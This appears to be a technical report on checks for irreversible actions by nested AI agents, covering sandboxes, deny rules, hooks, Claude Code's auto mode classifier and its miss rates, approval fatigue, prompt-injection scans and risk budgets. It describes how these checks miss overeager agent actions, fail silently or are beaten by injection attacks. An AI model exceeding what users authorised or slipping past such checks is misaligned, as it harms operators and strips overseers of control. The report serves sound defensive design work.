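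An agent is authority-bearing if it has the means to take an irreversible action. The patch writer becomes authority-bearing as soon as it has a login that can push to the main branch, even if it never pushes. A rule based on tools or arguments wouldn't flag anything until the push.

Wang's rule has weaknesses. It doesn't cover any harm the operator forgot to name. It also needs an accurate map of what each capability can reach, which is easy to get wrong, as the connection between a push and a release shows. If the operator defines the harm too broadly, for instance as any disclosure of any company data, nearly every agent with network access counts as authority-bearing and the label stops being useful. The rule also doesn't distinguish an outcome that takes two minutes to repair from one that lasts for years, so the operator still has to ask the five questions about each harm.

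Starting from outcomes seems best for a tree of agents, because it is the only one of these approaches that covers an agent before it acts. Rules about arguments can then identify the calls that lead to those outcomes. Tool annotations are mainly useful as a first guess about an unfamiliar server.

### Twelve actions classified

The classes below assume that the call works as intended and that the operator has made no special preparations beyond those in the first column.

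| Action | What the operator can restore | What remains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in an isolated copy of the code | Everything, by discarding the copy | Nothing | No external effect |
| Push to a review branch in a private repository, with no private data in it | Everything, by deleting the branch | Copies on colleagues' machines | Reversible |
| Push that triggers a release | The previous version of the code | Whatever the new version did while it ran | Irreversible, partly compensable |
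| Published package | At most the registry's listing, by withdrawing the version | Copies that people have installed | Irreversible |
| Email to a customer | Nothing | The customer's copy, and anything they did because of it | Irreversible, sometimes compensable |
| Dropped table with a tested backup | The table as it was at the last backup | The loss of any newer rows | Reversible if the loss and the delay are acceptable |
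| Dropped table without a backup | Nothing | The loss of the data | Irreversible |
| Card payment | The money, through a refund | Fees, and the time without the money | Compensable |
| Web request carrying private data | Nothing | The recipient's copy | Irreversible |
| Web request for a public page, with no private data in it | Nothing needs restoring | An entry in the site's log | No effect in most cases |
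| Force push over a colleague's commits | The commits, if someone still has a copy | Any work based on the wrong version | Reversible with a copy, otherwise irreversible |
| Giving an agent a deploy credential | The earlier access rules, by revoking the credential | Anything the agent deployed before that | Activation |

Revoking a credential stops later deployments but leaves earlier ones in place. When deciding whether to grant one, the operator should therefore assume the agent will use it.

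### Two actions whose class changes with context

Comparing a database's state before and after an agent cleans up can miss lost data. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a table and then dropped it, which harmlessly returned the database to its earlier state. In another, someone added a row to the new table before the agent dropped it. The drop erased that row, but the database again matched its starting state, so the comparison would have reported success. A safer procedure first checks whether anyone else has changed the table and, if so, leaves the table for a person to handle.

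Closing a browser tab can lose unsaved text. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages in three browsers, closed the tab and restored it. The text came back in every browser if the page had saved each keystroke on the user's machine. If the page had saved nothing, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. The tests used different settings in each browser, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Still, labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would be wrong in some of these cases.

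### Which steps in the payment repair are irreversible

The log reader's searches change nothing, and the patch writer's edits stay in its sandbox. A push to a review branch can be undone as long as the patch contains no customer data. Releasing the patch needs the most care.

Suppose the new version charges some customers twice, and nobody notices for ten minutes. At 60 payments a minute, the company has 600 payments to check. An engineer can release the previous version in a couple of minutes, but that repairs only the code. Refunds compensate the customers who paid twice, but they don't help someone whose rent payment failed because the second charge emptied the account.

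Restoring the old code may not be possible if the patch includes a database migration. If the migration deletes a column that the previous version needs, the company has to restore the column first, which requires a copy of the data. The engineer should ask for the migration separately, after the new version has run for a while.

The approval settings determine when the rollout agent's authority to deploy becomes active. If the engineer has to approve each deploy call, each approval activates that authority for one deployment. If the engineer approves deployments for the rest of the session, the first approval also covers every later deployment. If the harness doesn't ask for approval, the rollout agent has the authority from the moment it starts. The parent and the release agent then need the same scrutiny as the rollout agent, because either of them can start it.

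## Where to put a check before an irreversible action

The rollout agent's deploy command is the step in the payment repair that the company can't fully undo, so it needs a check before it runs. The operator can withhold the deploy tool, confine the process that uses it, apply fixed rules to the call, have a second model judge the call, or ask a person to approve it.

It makes sense to try the checks in that order because the first three work the same way every time and don't depend on anyone recognising a bad request. A classifier or a person sometimes misses one. People also miss more when they get more prompts, so each call that an earlier check settles makes the human check more useful.

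### Withhold the tool

An agent with no tool, credential or subagent for deploying can't deploy, regardless of its instructions. This prevents deployments caused by honest mistakes or planted instructions. However, someone has to write the tool lists, and jobs occasionally fail because an agent lacks something it needs.

An operator soon notices when a subagent's tool list is too short, because the agent reports that it is stuck or returns an incomplete answer. An extra tool goes unnoticed until an agent uses it. The operator can find it sooner by asking each subagent, in a test environment, to do what it shouldn't be able to do.

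Built-in subagents are easy to overlook because nobody in the company wrote them. For unattended runs and programs built on the SDK, Claude Code has one setting that removes all its built-in subagents, so agents can start only the ones the operator has defined.

### Confine the process

If an agent needs a shell, a sandbox can confine it in ways that a tool list can't. Anthropic distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what an action can reach once it runs, from the permission mode, which controls whether Claude Code asks before taking the action.

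Sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default. In auto mode, the agent names the addresses a command needs, and approval opens them for that command only. The sandbox can't evaluate what the command sends there. If the code host is one of the approved addresses, the agent can write to every repository its credential covers.

A sandboxed command can still delete the working folder, so anything that exists only there needs a copy elsewhere. Claude Code may retry a command outside the sandbox unless the operator turns on strict sandbox mode. That setting seems right for any agent whose shell could reach a live system.

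The main drawback of sandboxing is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, calls it safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need the network. Unlike an overly tight sandbox, which produces error messages, an overly loose one produces nothing unusual, and only a network log would show where the data went.

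An isolated working copy confines a subagent less, because it protects the user's files but leaves the network open. According to Anthropic, the copy starts by default from the repository's default branch, not from the version the parent agent is working on. A subagent writing a patch could therefore fix the wrong version of the code and still pass every test.

Anthropic requires the whole program to run inside a container, virtual machine or similar sandbox when a session skips all permission checks. The sandbox protects the host machine, but an email connector inside it can still send email.

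### Apply fixed rules to arguments and destinations

Fixed rules suit an agent that needs a tool for some purposes but not others. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks matching calls in every permission mode, and an ask rule forces a prompt even in modes that skip most prompts. These rules compare the text of a command with a pattern, so they can miss forms of the command that the rule's author didn't think of.

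The check should sit in the service that carries out the action where possible. For example, branch protection on the code host checks every push to the main branch, no matter which agent ran the command or how it was written. A deny rule in the harness still helps because it stops the call earlier and returns the reason to the agent.

A hook, a small program that runs before a tool call, can make finer distinctions than a pattern. For example, it can check whether a person has reviewed the commit that the agent is trying to deploy. If the hook exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call and shows the agent the hook's message. Hooks in the session's settings run before every subagent's tool calls, while hooks in a subagent's definition run only for that subagent.

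Hooks can fail silently. On macOS and Linux, a hook script that lacks permission to run fails without blocking anything. Claude Code also skips the hooks in a project's subagent definition until the user has trusted the project folder, although the subagent still runs. For its database example, Anthropic suggests asking the subagent to run an UPDATE command and confirming that the hook blocks it. This test is worth repeating after each software update and after installing a mod, since mods can change the outcome of some permission checks.

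Unattended runs can reverse the usual default by using the dontAsk mode, which refuses everything the operator hasn't listed. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs with no mode set also refuse any call that needs approval, unless the operator has supplied another way to approve it.

Fixed rules don't account for what the user wanted. For example, a rule that permits reviewed patches on the payment servers will also permit one that the engineer meant to hold back until Monday.

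### Let a classifier judge: Claude Code's auto mode

A classifier tries to judge intent. In auto mode, Claude Code handles each call in a fixed order:

1. It applies the operator's allow, ask and deny rules, with a few exceptions. On entering auto mode, it sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. It runs read-only actions and edits inside the working folder, apart from edits to protected files such as its own settings and the first read outside that folder.
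3. It sends nearly everything else to a second model, the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule that the call matched, and can look for a safer way to do the job.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes tool results and the agent's commentary from this input, so text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like prompt injection.

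If an agent asks to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, a classifier that doesn't see the agent's commentary or tool results can't determine whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. But when Anthropic tested alternatives, adding the commentary and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user authorised. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

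#### Published error rates

The March version had two stages. The first made a fast yes-or-no decision and was biased towards blocking. Only the calls it flagged went to the second stage, which reasoned about them before deciding.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous call allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
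| 1,000 generated attempts to send data out | Dangerous call allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous calls through. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions in the second set, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These actions came from real sessions in which Claude had tried to do too much, so they are probably the best guide to ordinary use. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number".

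In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it could treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where consent is hardest to judge.

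In March, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By November, it ran on Sonnet 5 by default and received more information about the repository, so the table may no longer describe it well.

#### Checks on subagents

The classifier reviews a subagent's work at three points, according to Anthropic.

The classifier reads the task message before the subagent starts and can refuse the delegation. This is the last point at which it can compare the task with what the user asked for, because inside the subagent the parent's message takes the place of the user's and every task looks authorised.

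While the subagent works, each of its calls goes through the same order of checks as the parent's.

When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, because even a subagent with a harmless task may have read a planted instruction. The classifier can't withhold the report, so if it finds a problem, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top. If the classifier is unavailable, the report includes a note for the parent to verify the work. By then, anything the subagent has deployed or sent is outside the company's control, so the first two checks matter more for irreversible actions.

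The classifier also reviews messages that agents send each other while they work.

#### After repeated blocks

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action. The operator can't change either limit.

During an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the threshold. By November, it blocked the action and let the agent continue. This keeps a long job going, but it also leaves an agent running after it has repeatedly tried something forbidden. An operator who prefers the old behaviour has to monitor the log of blocked actions and stop the run. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the call.

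#### Instructions and approvals in conversation

A user can add restrictions to auto mode by typing them in the conversation. If the user types "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes that message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

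Approvals have to be specific. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, and some actions stay blocked no matter what the user types.

#### What a command will do

A classifier that reads commands may fail to predict what they will do. *Shall We Approve?* gives two examples of commands that the user had asked for and auto mode allowed. A deployment tool copied the project to a test folder but also overwrote a source file. A migration command updated the database but also dropped three tables.

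The proposed remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the approver a short report of its effects. In the second example, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was reason enough to block the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record of the trial run. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The trial run added roughly half a second for each command that the approver allowed, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. That seems worth the added time and money for commands that affect files and local databases. A payment or an email is harder to test in a trial run because it takes effect on someone else's system.

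### Ask a person

A person can know things that no rule or transcript contains, such as that the payment company's busiest hour starts in ten minutes. But asking a person takes time and interrupts other work. When this check fails, there is usually no sign of it, because a careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after seeing many of them. Most figures on it come from Anthropic. In March, its engineers reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe.

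A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers refused only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that auto mode stopped alone, and 110 would still have passed. Adding an ordinary prompt after the classifier would help very little with reviewers like these.

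People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a plan than a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Users may reject a plan only because they want different work, so the gap doesn't measure caution alone. Still, it suggests that agents should ask rarely, and ask about a result that the person can picture, such as "replace the card check on all payment servers".

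The harness also needs a rule for what to do when nobody responds to a request for approval. When an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical folder such as the user's home folder, Claude Code shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind without asking. Refusing unless someone approves seems the right default for deployments and payments too.

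Developers building their own programs should check that approval requests reach a person. In the TypeScript SDK, a developer can mark a custom tool as always needing approval, but Anthropic notes that in auto, plan or bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code can approve calls to that tool before the developer's approval function runs.

### The decision to make auto mode the default

Auto mode launched in March 2026 as a research preview. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

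Anthropic's case for auto mode was partly that many users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. About 43% had pre-approved an entire programming language interpreter, which permits nearly anything. For these users, auto mode replaced a check that had mostly disappeared. It also let agents work longer without stopping. Team and Enterprise customers who used it shipped about 25% more code changes, though early adopters may differ from other customers in other ways.

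The announcement gives three more results:

- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode.
- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, it caught about half of those it had previously missed.
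- Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex's comparable mode, failed in 5.83% of attempts.

The last result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. The latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks with the checks bypassed, so the classifier had little left to stop. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the security researcher Rehberger later attacked Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. One attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that a score of zero on one test set doesn't guarantee that auto mode will stop other attacks.

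Critics can also object to the comparison with people, because the testers worked on a project that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if it broke. An engineer about to change her own company's payment service may check more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. All these figures come from Anthropic or from tests it arranged.

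Anthropic concedes in its March post that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In the August announcement, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The evidence supports using auto mode in place of dozens of routine prompts, which few people seem to read, but not removing the person from the few decisions that can't be undone. An operator can use auto mode and add an ask rule for each irreversible tool.

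### The scan of subagent reports

A check on the deploy command comes late if a misleading report has already persuaded the parent to deploy. Claude Code therefore scans each subagent's final report before the parent reads it. The scan never removes or rewords anything, and makes two kinds of change:

- If the report contains text that imitates Claude Code's own messages or the start of a new turn in the conversation, the scan inserts a backslash so that it reads as ordinary text.
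- If the report imitates a system tag or mentions certain permission settings, the scan adds a line at the top to flag the match.

A flag isn't proof of an attack. A subagent asked to review the company's permission settings would trigger it by doing its job.

The scan detects patterns, not bad intent, and Anthropic doesn't offer it as a substitute for limiting a subagent's access. Any tool call the parent makes because of a report still has to pass the usual permission checks and sandbox. The scan won't catch a report that wrongly blames yesterday's update for the payment failure, because the mistake doesn't match any pattern. The parent can reduce the risk of acting on such a report by asking for the log lines behind each conclusion and checking them first.

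### Narrow authority at each delegation

The checks so far apply to individual agents and calls. Another approach limits the whole chain, by making sure that a subagent never has more authority than the agent that started it:

authority of the child = authority of the parent ∩ what the parent grants

The symbol ∩ means the overlap. Suppose the release agent may deploy any reviewed patch to the payment servers until 6 p.m. It starts the rollout agent with permission to deploy one particular patch to any server for ten minutes. The rollout agent can deploy that patch only to the payment servers, for ten minutes or until 6 p.m., whichever comes first. No subagent further down the chain can have more authority than the agent that started it.

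OpenClaw applies a version of this rule inside one harness by making children inherit their parent's restrictions by default. An outside service that receives a valid password has no information about the agents using it, so it can't enforce those restrictions unless they are attached to the credential.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes such a credential, based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records which permissions the user has delegated to the agent. A service that receives these tokens can refuse requests outside those permissions and log both the user and the agent. The proposed system also translates limits written in ordinary language into structured access rules that a person can inspect. The paper includes no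 experiment measuring how many harmful actions the design would prevent.

A service can enforce the narrowing itself by using macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions and a signature computed from all of them in sequence. Anyone who holds one can add a restriction and compute the new signature, so a parent can narrow a subagent's credential without contacting the service first. A subagent that receives only the narrowed version can't remove the restriction, because it can't recover the earlier signature. The service verifies the macaroon by recomputing the signature with its secret key and checking each restriction.

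Both designs require the services to understand the new tokens. A service refuses and logs the request when a grant is too narrow, but everything appears to work when a grant is too broad. Narrowing also fails if the subagent can find a broader credential elsewhere, such as the engineer's own login left in a shell. An agent authorized to deploy one patch can still deploy it at a bad time, so the decision to grant that authority needs its own check.

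### The checks for the release agent

The release agent can't deploy anything itself, but it can start the rollout agent, so the checks have to cover both. Suppose the engineer now runs the repair in auto mode.

| Check | Setting for the payment repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool | The release agent has only Read and Agent | It starts the rollout agent too early |
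| Confine the process | Neither agent has a shell, and the parent's and patch writer's shells run in a strict sandbox | The deploy server runs outside the sandbox |
| Fixed rules | The deploy server accepts only commits that have passed their tests and a person's review, and refuses database migrations | The reviewed patch contains a mistake |
| Classifier | Auto mode reviews the task messages to the release agent and the rollout agent | It treats "repair it" as consent to a release |
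| Person | An ask rule covers the deploy server's tools | The engineer approves without reading |

The company should put the fixed rules in the deploy server, where they apply to every agent. The server can also issue a token that works for one patch on the payment servers and expires after ten minutes, so a later deployment needs a new decision.

The ask rule takes effect before the classifier, so the classifier never makes the final decision about the deployment. It may still block the parent from starting the release agent earlier on, because the engineer never mentioned a release. In that case, the engineer can approve the release by naming the patch and the servers.

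The prompt should give the engineer enough information to make an informed decision. If the deploy tool requires the patch's identifier, the target servers and the version to restore after a failed release, the engineer sees all three in the request. The earlier checks can make this one of very few prompts in the repair, so the engineer is more likely to read it. If nobody answers, the harness should refuse the call and leave the tested patch waiting for review.

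## How risk adds up as the number of agents grows

No set of checks catches every bad deployment, so each agent that can deploy code adds some chance of harm. The total risk from a tree of agents depends on how many agents can deploy and how reliable those agents are.

### The arithmetic for independent agents

Suppose each authority-bearing agent causes harm with probability p = 0.005, or once in 200 runs, and the agents fail independently of each other. One agent then avoids harm with probability 0.995, and n agents all avoid it with probability 0.995ⁿ. In general,

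chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every agent starts three authority-bearing children and the spawn depth is 3, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 such agents, and the chance of at least one harm is 18.2%. If only two of the 40 can do harm, the chance is about 1%.

| Authority-bearing agents | Chance of harm at p = 0.005 | Chance of harm at p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
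| 2 | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| 156 | 54.2% | 1.5% |
| 405 | 86.9% | 4.0% |

To cut the 40-agent tree's risk to 1% without reducing any agent's authority, the company would have to make every agent 20 times more reliable. Removing the deploy tool from 38 of them has the same effect and is usually much easier.

The value 0.005 is only an illustration, and the true figure for a deploying agent could be far higher or lower. The formula also assumes that agents are independent, which real agents probably aren't.

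### A risk budget charged at activation

An operator can limit the total directly by giving the whole tree a risk budget, such as a 5% chance of the harm in question. Molly Wang proposes charging this budget when an agent receives the means to do harm (activation), so that starting a sandboxed agent costs nothing. A program outside the agents, called the governor, keeps the balance and handles each request as follows:

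1. It records which agent is asking, through which chain of parents, and for exactly what action and arguments.
2. It applies the fixed rules and refuses anything they forbid.
3. It works out a charge, which is an upper limit on the probability that this action causes the harm.
4. If the charge is larger than the remaining balance, it refuses or asks for a narrower request.
5. Otherwise, it deducts the charge and authorises one execution.

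The governor must do the last step as a single operation, to avoid the race condition that lets subagents exceed a shared token budget. A request that a person has approved still goes through the same steps, and the same amount is deducted from the budget.

With a risk budget of 0.05, a tree of agents can deploy five times if each deployment uses 0.01. The governor does not restore the 0.01 when a deployment turns out to be harmless. If it did, the tree could keep deploying until something went wrong. A hundred deployments with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of causing at least one harm.

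A parent can also divide its share of the budget between itself and its children, as long as the parts never add up to more than that share. With a share of 0.05, for example, it could keep 0.01 for its own action and give two children 0.02 each.

### The proof by the union bound

The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. If two events each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is at most 2%, whether or not the events are related.

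Call the budget δ, the harm from activation i Hᵢ, and its charge aᵢ. The governor must choose each charge so that

P(Hᵢ | everything known before activation i) ≤ aᵢ

and must keep the sum of the charges at or below δ. Then

P(any harm) ≤ Σ P(Hᵢ) = Σ E[P(Hᵢ | history)] ≤ E[Σ aᵢ] ≤ δ

The first step is the union bound. The second writes each probability as an average of conditional probabilities over everything that might have happened beforehand. The third replaces each conditional probability with its charge, which is at least as large, and the last applies the limit on the sum of the charges. The result holds for the first n activations for every n, so it also holds for a tree that never stops growing.

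The bound holds even if agents don't fail independently and nobody knows the shape of the tree in advance. Suppose five deployments each have exactly a 1% risk. The chance of at least one harm is 4.9% if they fail independently, and 1% if they can only fail together because of a shared fault. Both are below the bound of 5%.

### Charging at spawning or at activation

The alternative is to count the risk of every agent when its parent starts it. With the same figures, the tree could then have only five children, even if four of them drafted patches that nobody used.

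Every agent that acts must first be started, so charging only for agents that act never uses more of the budget than charging for every agent started. Any plan that fits the budget under spawn charging therefore also fits under activation charging, with the same actions and the same risk. This comparison assumes that spawn charging never returns the charge for a discarded agent. If it did, the parent could start a sixth candidate after rejecting one of the first five, which would remove much of the difference between the two rules.

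Wang estimated the benefit with a simulation of 200,000 episodes. In each one, a parent generates some number of candidates, gives each a noisy quality score and activates the highest-scoring one. Quality ranges from 0 to 1, and each candidate adds a computing penalty of 0.004. Wang used half of the episodes to choose the best number of candidates and the other half to test that choice.

| | Charge at spawning | Charge at activation |
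|---|---|---|
| Candidates per episode | 5 | 14 |
| Risk budget spent | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Mean net utility | 0.6971 | 0.7372 |

The difference is 0.0401, or 5.75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0391 to 0.0411. The interval is narrow because the simulation is large, and it doesn't measure how closely the setup resembles real agents.

The simulation contains no language model and no harmful events. It assumes that the 0.01 charge is valid for every candidate regardless of quality, but a real patch that scores well might also be riskier. The size of the gain also depends on the chosen figures. Spawn charging stops at five candidates because 5 × 0.01 uses up the budget. If the charge were 0.0035, spawn charging would also allow 14 candidates, and the difference would vanish. The result shows that charging for unused candidates can be wasteful, but it doesn't estimate how much a company would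 gain by changing its accounting.

### The reproduction number

A budget stops a tree that is already running. To predict whether a design will tend to produce too many authority-bearing agents, Wang borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. If an authority-bearing agent starts m candidates on average, and each receives authority with probability s, then its average number of authority-bearing children is

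R_A = m × s

Each of those children has, on average, R_A such children of its own, so the layers contain an average of 1, R_A, R_A², R_A³ and so on. These numbers shrink and add up to 1/(1 − R_A) when R_A is below 1, and grow when it is above 1.

The model assumes no depth limit and independent failures. Let x be the chance of harm anywhere in the tree. To avoid harm, the first agent has to be harmless, and so does the tree below each authority-bearing child. Each of those smaller trees has the same structure as the whole, so its chance of harm is also x. If the number of authority-bearing children varies randomly around its average in the standard way for counts (a Poisson distribution), this gives

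1 − x = (1 − p) × e^(−R_A · x)

For small p and x, taking logarithms turns this into

p ≈ (1 − R_A)x + x²/2

When R_A is below 1, the x² term hardly matters and x is about p/(1 − R_A). At R_A = 0.6, the tree has 2.5 agents with authority on average, so the chance of harm is about 2.5 times that of a single agent.

At exactly 1, the first term disappears and x, the chance of harm, is about √(2p). Making agents safer then helps much less than expected, since halving p from 0.005 to 0.0025 lowers x only from 9.68% to about 6.9%.

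When R_A is above 1, x is too large for the approximation. The tree may then grow forever, and if it does, it is certain to cause harm eventually, however small p is. The chance of harm is therefore at least the chance of endless growth, which is 51.10% at R_A = 1.4.

| R_A | Chance of harm at p = 0.005 | Chance of harm at p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
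| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

An agent can search widely, starting three candidates for example, and still keep R_A below 1 if fewer than a third of them receive authority on average. When children inherit all of their parent's tools, s is 1 and R_A equals the number of children. Claude Code comes close to this when nobody has written tools lists.

The budget δ limits the reproduction number R_A. If each activation uses r of the budget, the expected total use is r/(1 − R_A), which stays within δ only if R_A is at most 1 − r/δ. With δ = 0.05 and r = 0.01, the limit is 0.8, which corresponds to an average of five authority-bearing agents per run. A particular run can still have many more than five, so the governor has to keep checking how much of the budget remains.

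One weakness of the formula is that it follows only the children of authority-bearing agents. An operator who left out the payment repair's release agent, which can only start the rollout agent, would therefore underestimate R_A.

A second version of the model allows several types of agent, with different charges and different numbers of children. It also produces a price for risk, which is the value an action must add per unit of charge to be justified. For example, if the price is $300 per 0.01 of charge, and a first deploying agent would add $1,000 of value, a second $400 and a third $100, each at a charge of 0.01, the system should have two deploying agents because the third would add less than $300. This calculation limits only the average charge over many runs, so it can guide the design but can't replace the limit on each run.

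### What a depth limit changes

The jump in risk above R_A = 1 requires a tree that can grow without limit, and real harnesses don't allow that. Claude Code stops at three layers of subagents by default and OpenClaw at five. An appendix to Wang's paper gives a version of the equation that can be applied one layer at a time. The table uses this version with p = 0.005.

| R_A | 3 layers | 5 layers | No limit |
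|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| 1.4 | 3.4% | 7.5% | 51.9% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 71.0% | 94.1% |

With three layers, there is no threshold at R_A = 1. At R_A = 1.4, the risk is 3.4% instead of 51.9%, and making each agent safer is effective again. With five layers and p = 0.00001, the risk falls to about 0.016%. According to Wang's paper, a depth limit removes the floor under the risk but doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. In the bottom row, for example, a three-layer tree still has a 17.5% chance of harm.

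For a harness with a low depth limit, the expected number of authority-bearing agents is a better guide than whether R_A is above or below 1. R_A is still useful for predicting what happens if someone raises the limit. At R_A = 3, going from three layers to five quadruples the risk. In OpenClaw, when the operator changes the limit, existing sessions also gain or lose the tools for starting subagents.

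### How selection makes a correct estimate wrong

The risk budget works only if each deduction covers the risk of the branch the parent agent chose. An estimate that is correct on average may be too low for that branch.

In Wang's example, half of the candidate branches are harmless and the other half cause harm with probability 2r. A monitor that reports a risk of r for every candidate is right on average. But if the parent can tell the two groups apart and activates only risky branches, each activation has a risk of 2r, twice what the monitor reports. If r is 0.01, a risk budget of 0.05 allows five activations, which together have a 9.6% chance of causing harm.

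A parent can make this kind of selection without bad intent. It may forward the difficult or suspicious cases because those need action. In a code repair, it may prefer the patch that changes the most because that patch looks most complete. In a recursive system, each layer can repeat the selection.

The error can also be much larger than a factor of two. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) gives a counterexample about a classifier that can stop and answer at any of several points. At each point, the classifier is wrong in, say, 5% of cases, a different 5% each time. In each of those cases, it reports that it is unsure at every other point. A rule that accepts the first confident answer, without access to the correct answer, makes all of these errors, so with ten stopping points it is wrong 50% of the time.

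One remedy, used in *Dual-Frontier* (2026), is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 14 candidates and a 1% limit on the chance that any certificate fails, each certificate may fail only 0.07% of the time. This guarantee holds for any choice among the 14, provided the group was fixed beforehand. But it brings back a penalty for every candidate, which activation charging was supposed to remove. The penalty is now a need for stronger evidence instead of a deduction from the budget.

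*Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses new test data at every stage of selection. This keeps the estimates valid even when earlier results determine which cases continue and how the next stage scores them. In a simulated three-stage inventory problem, 81.98% of cases met all the requirements, against a target of 81.82%. But each stage needs its own set of cases that have passed the earlier stages, and a stage with a 99% target needs at least 99 of them.

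### Where a valid charge could come from

The theorem takes the charges as given, as Wang says, so an operator has to get them from another source. Wang adds that a score from a learned monitor isn't a valid charge on its own.

The most direct way to measure the risk is to run many trials and count the harms. If n independent trials produce none, the operator can be 95% confident that the risk per trial is below p once (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes 299 trials, below 0.5% takes 598, and below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If a harm occurs during the trials, more are needed.

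Tool calls from the same run aren't separate trials because each depends on the ones before it. For this reason, *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding which tool calls an agent may make without a check, takes only one record from each run. Its statistical bound also requires more records than a simple count would. Even with no observed harm, a 1% limit at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 records.

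Results from other fields suggest that charges as low as 0.01 are hard to justify:

- *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tried to certify limits on wrong answers from language models. Half of its 20 repeats succeeded for a limit of 1.5%, a quarter for 1% and none for 0.5%.
- *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) certified a 5% limit on harm from clinical recommendations for two of three medical datasets, and a 1% limit for none of them.

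Neither concerns deployments, and a company that can run thousands of automatic tests may do better. But if the lowest defensible risk estimate for an action is 0.05, a risk budget of 0.05 allows only one action and loses much of its purpose.

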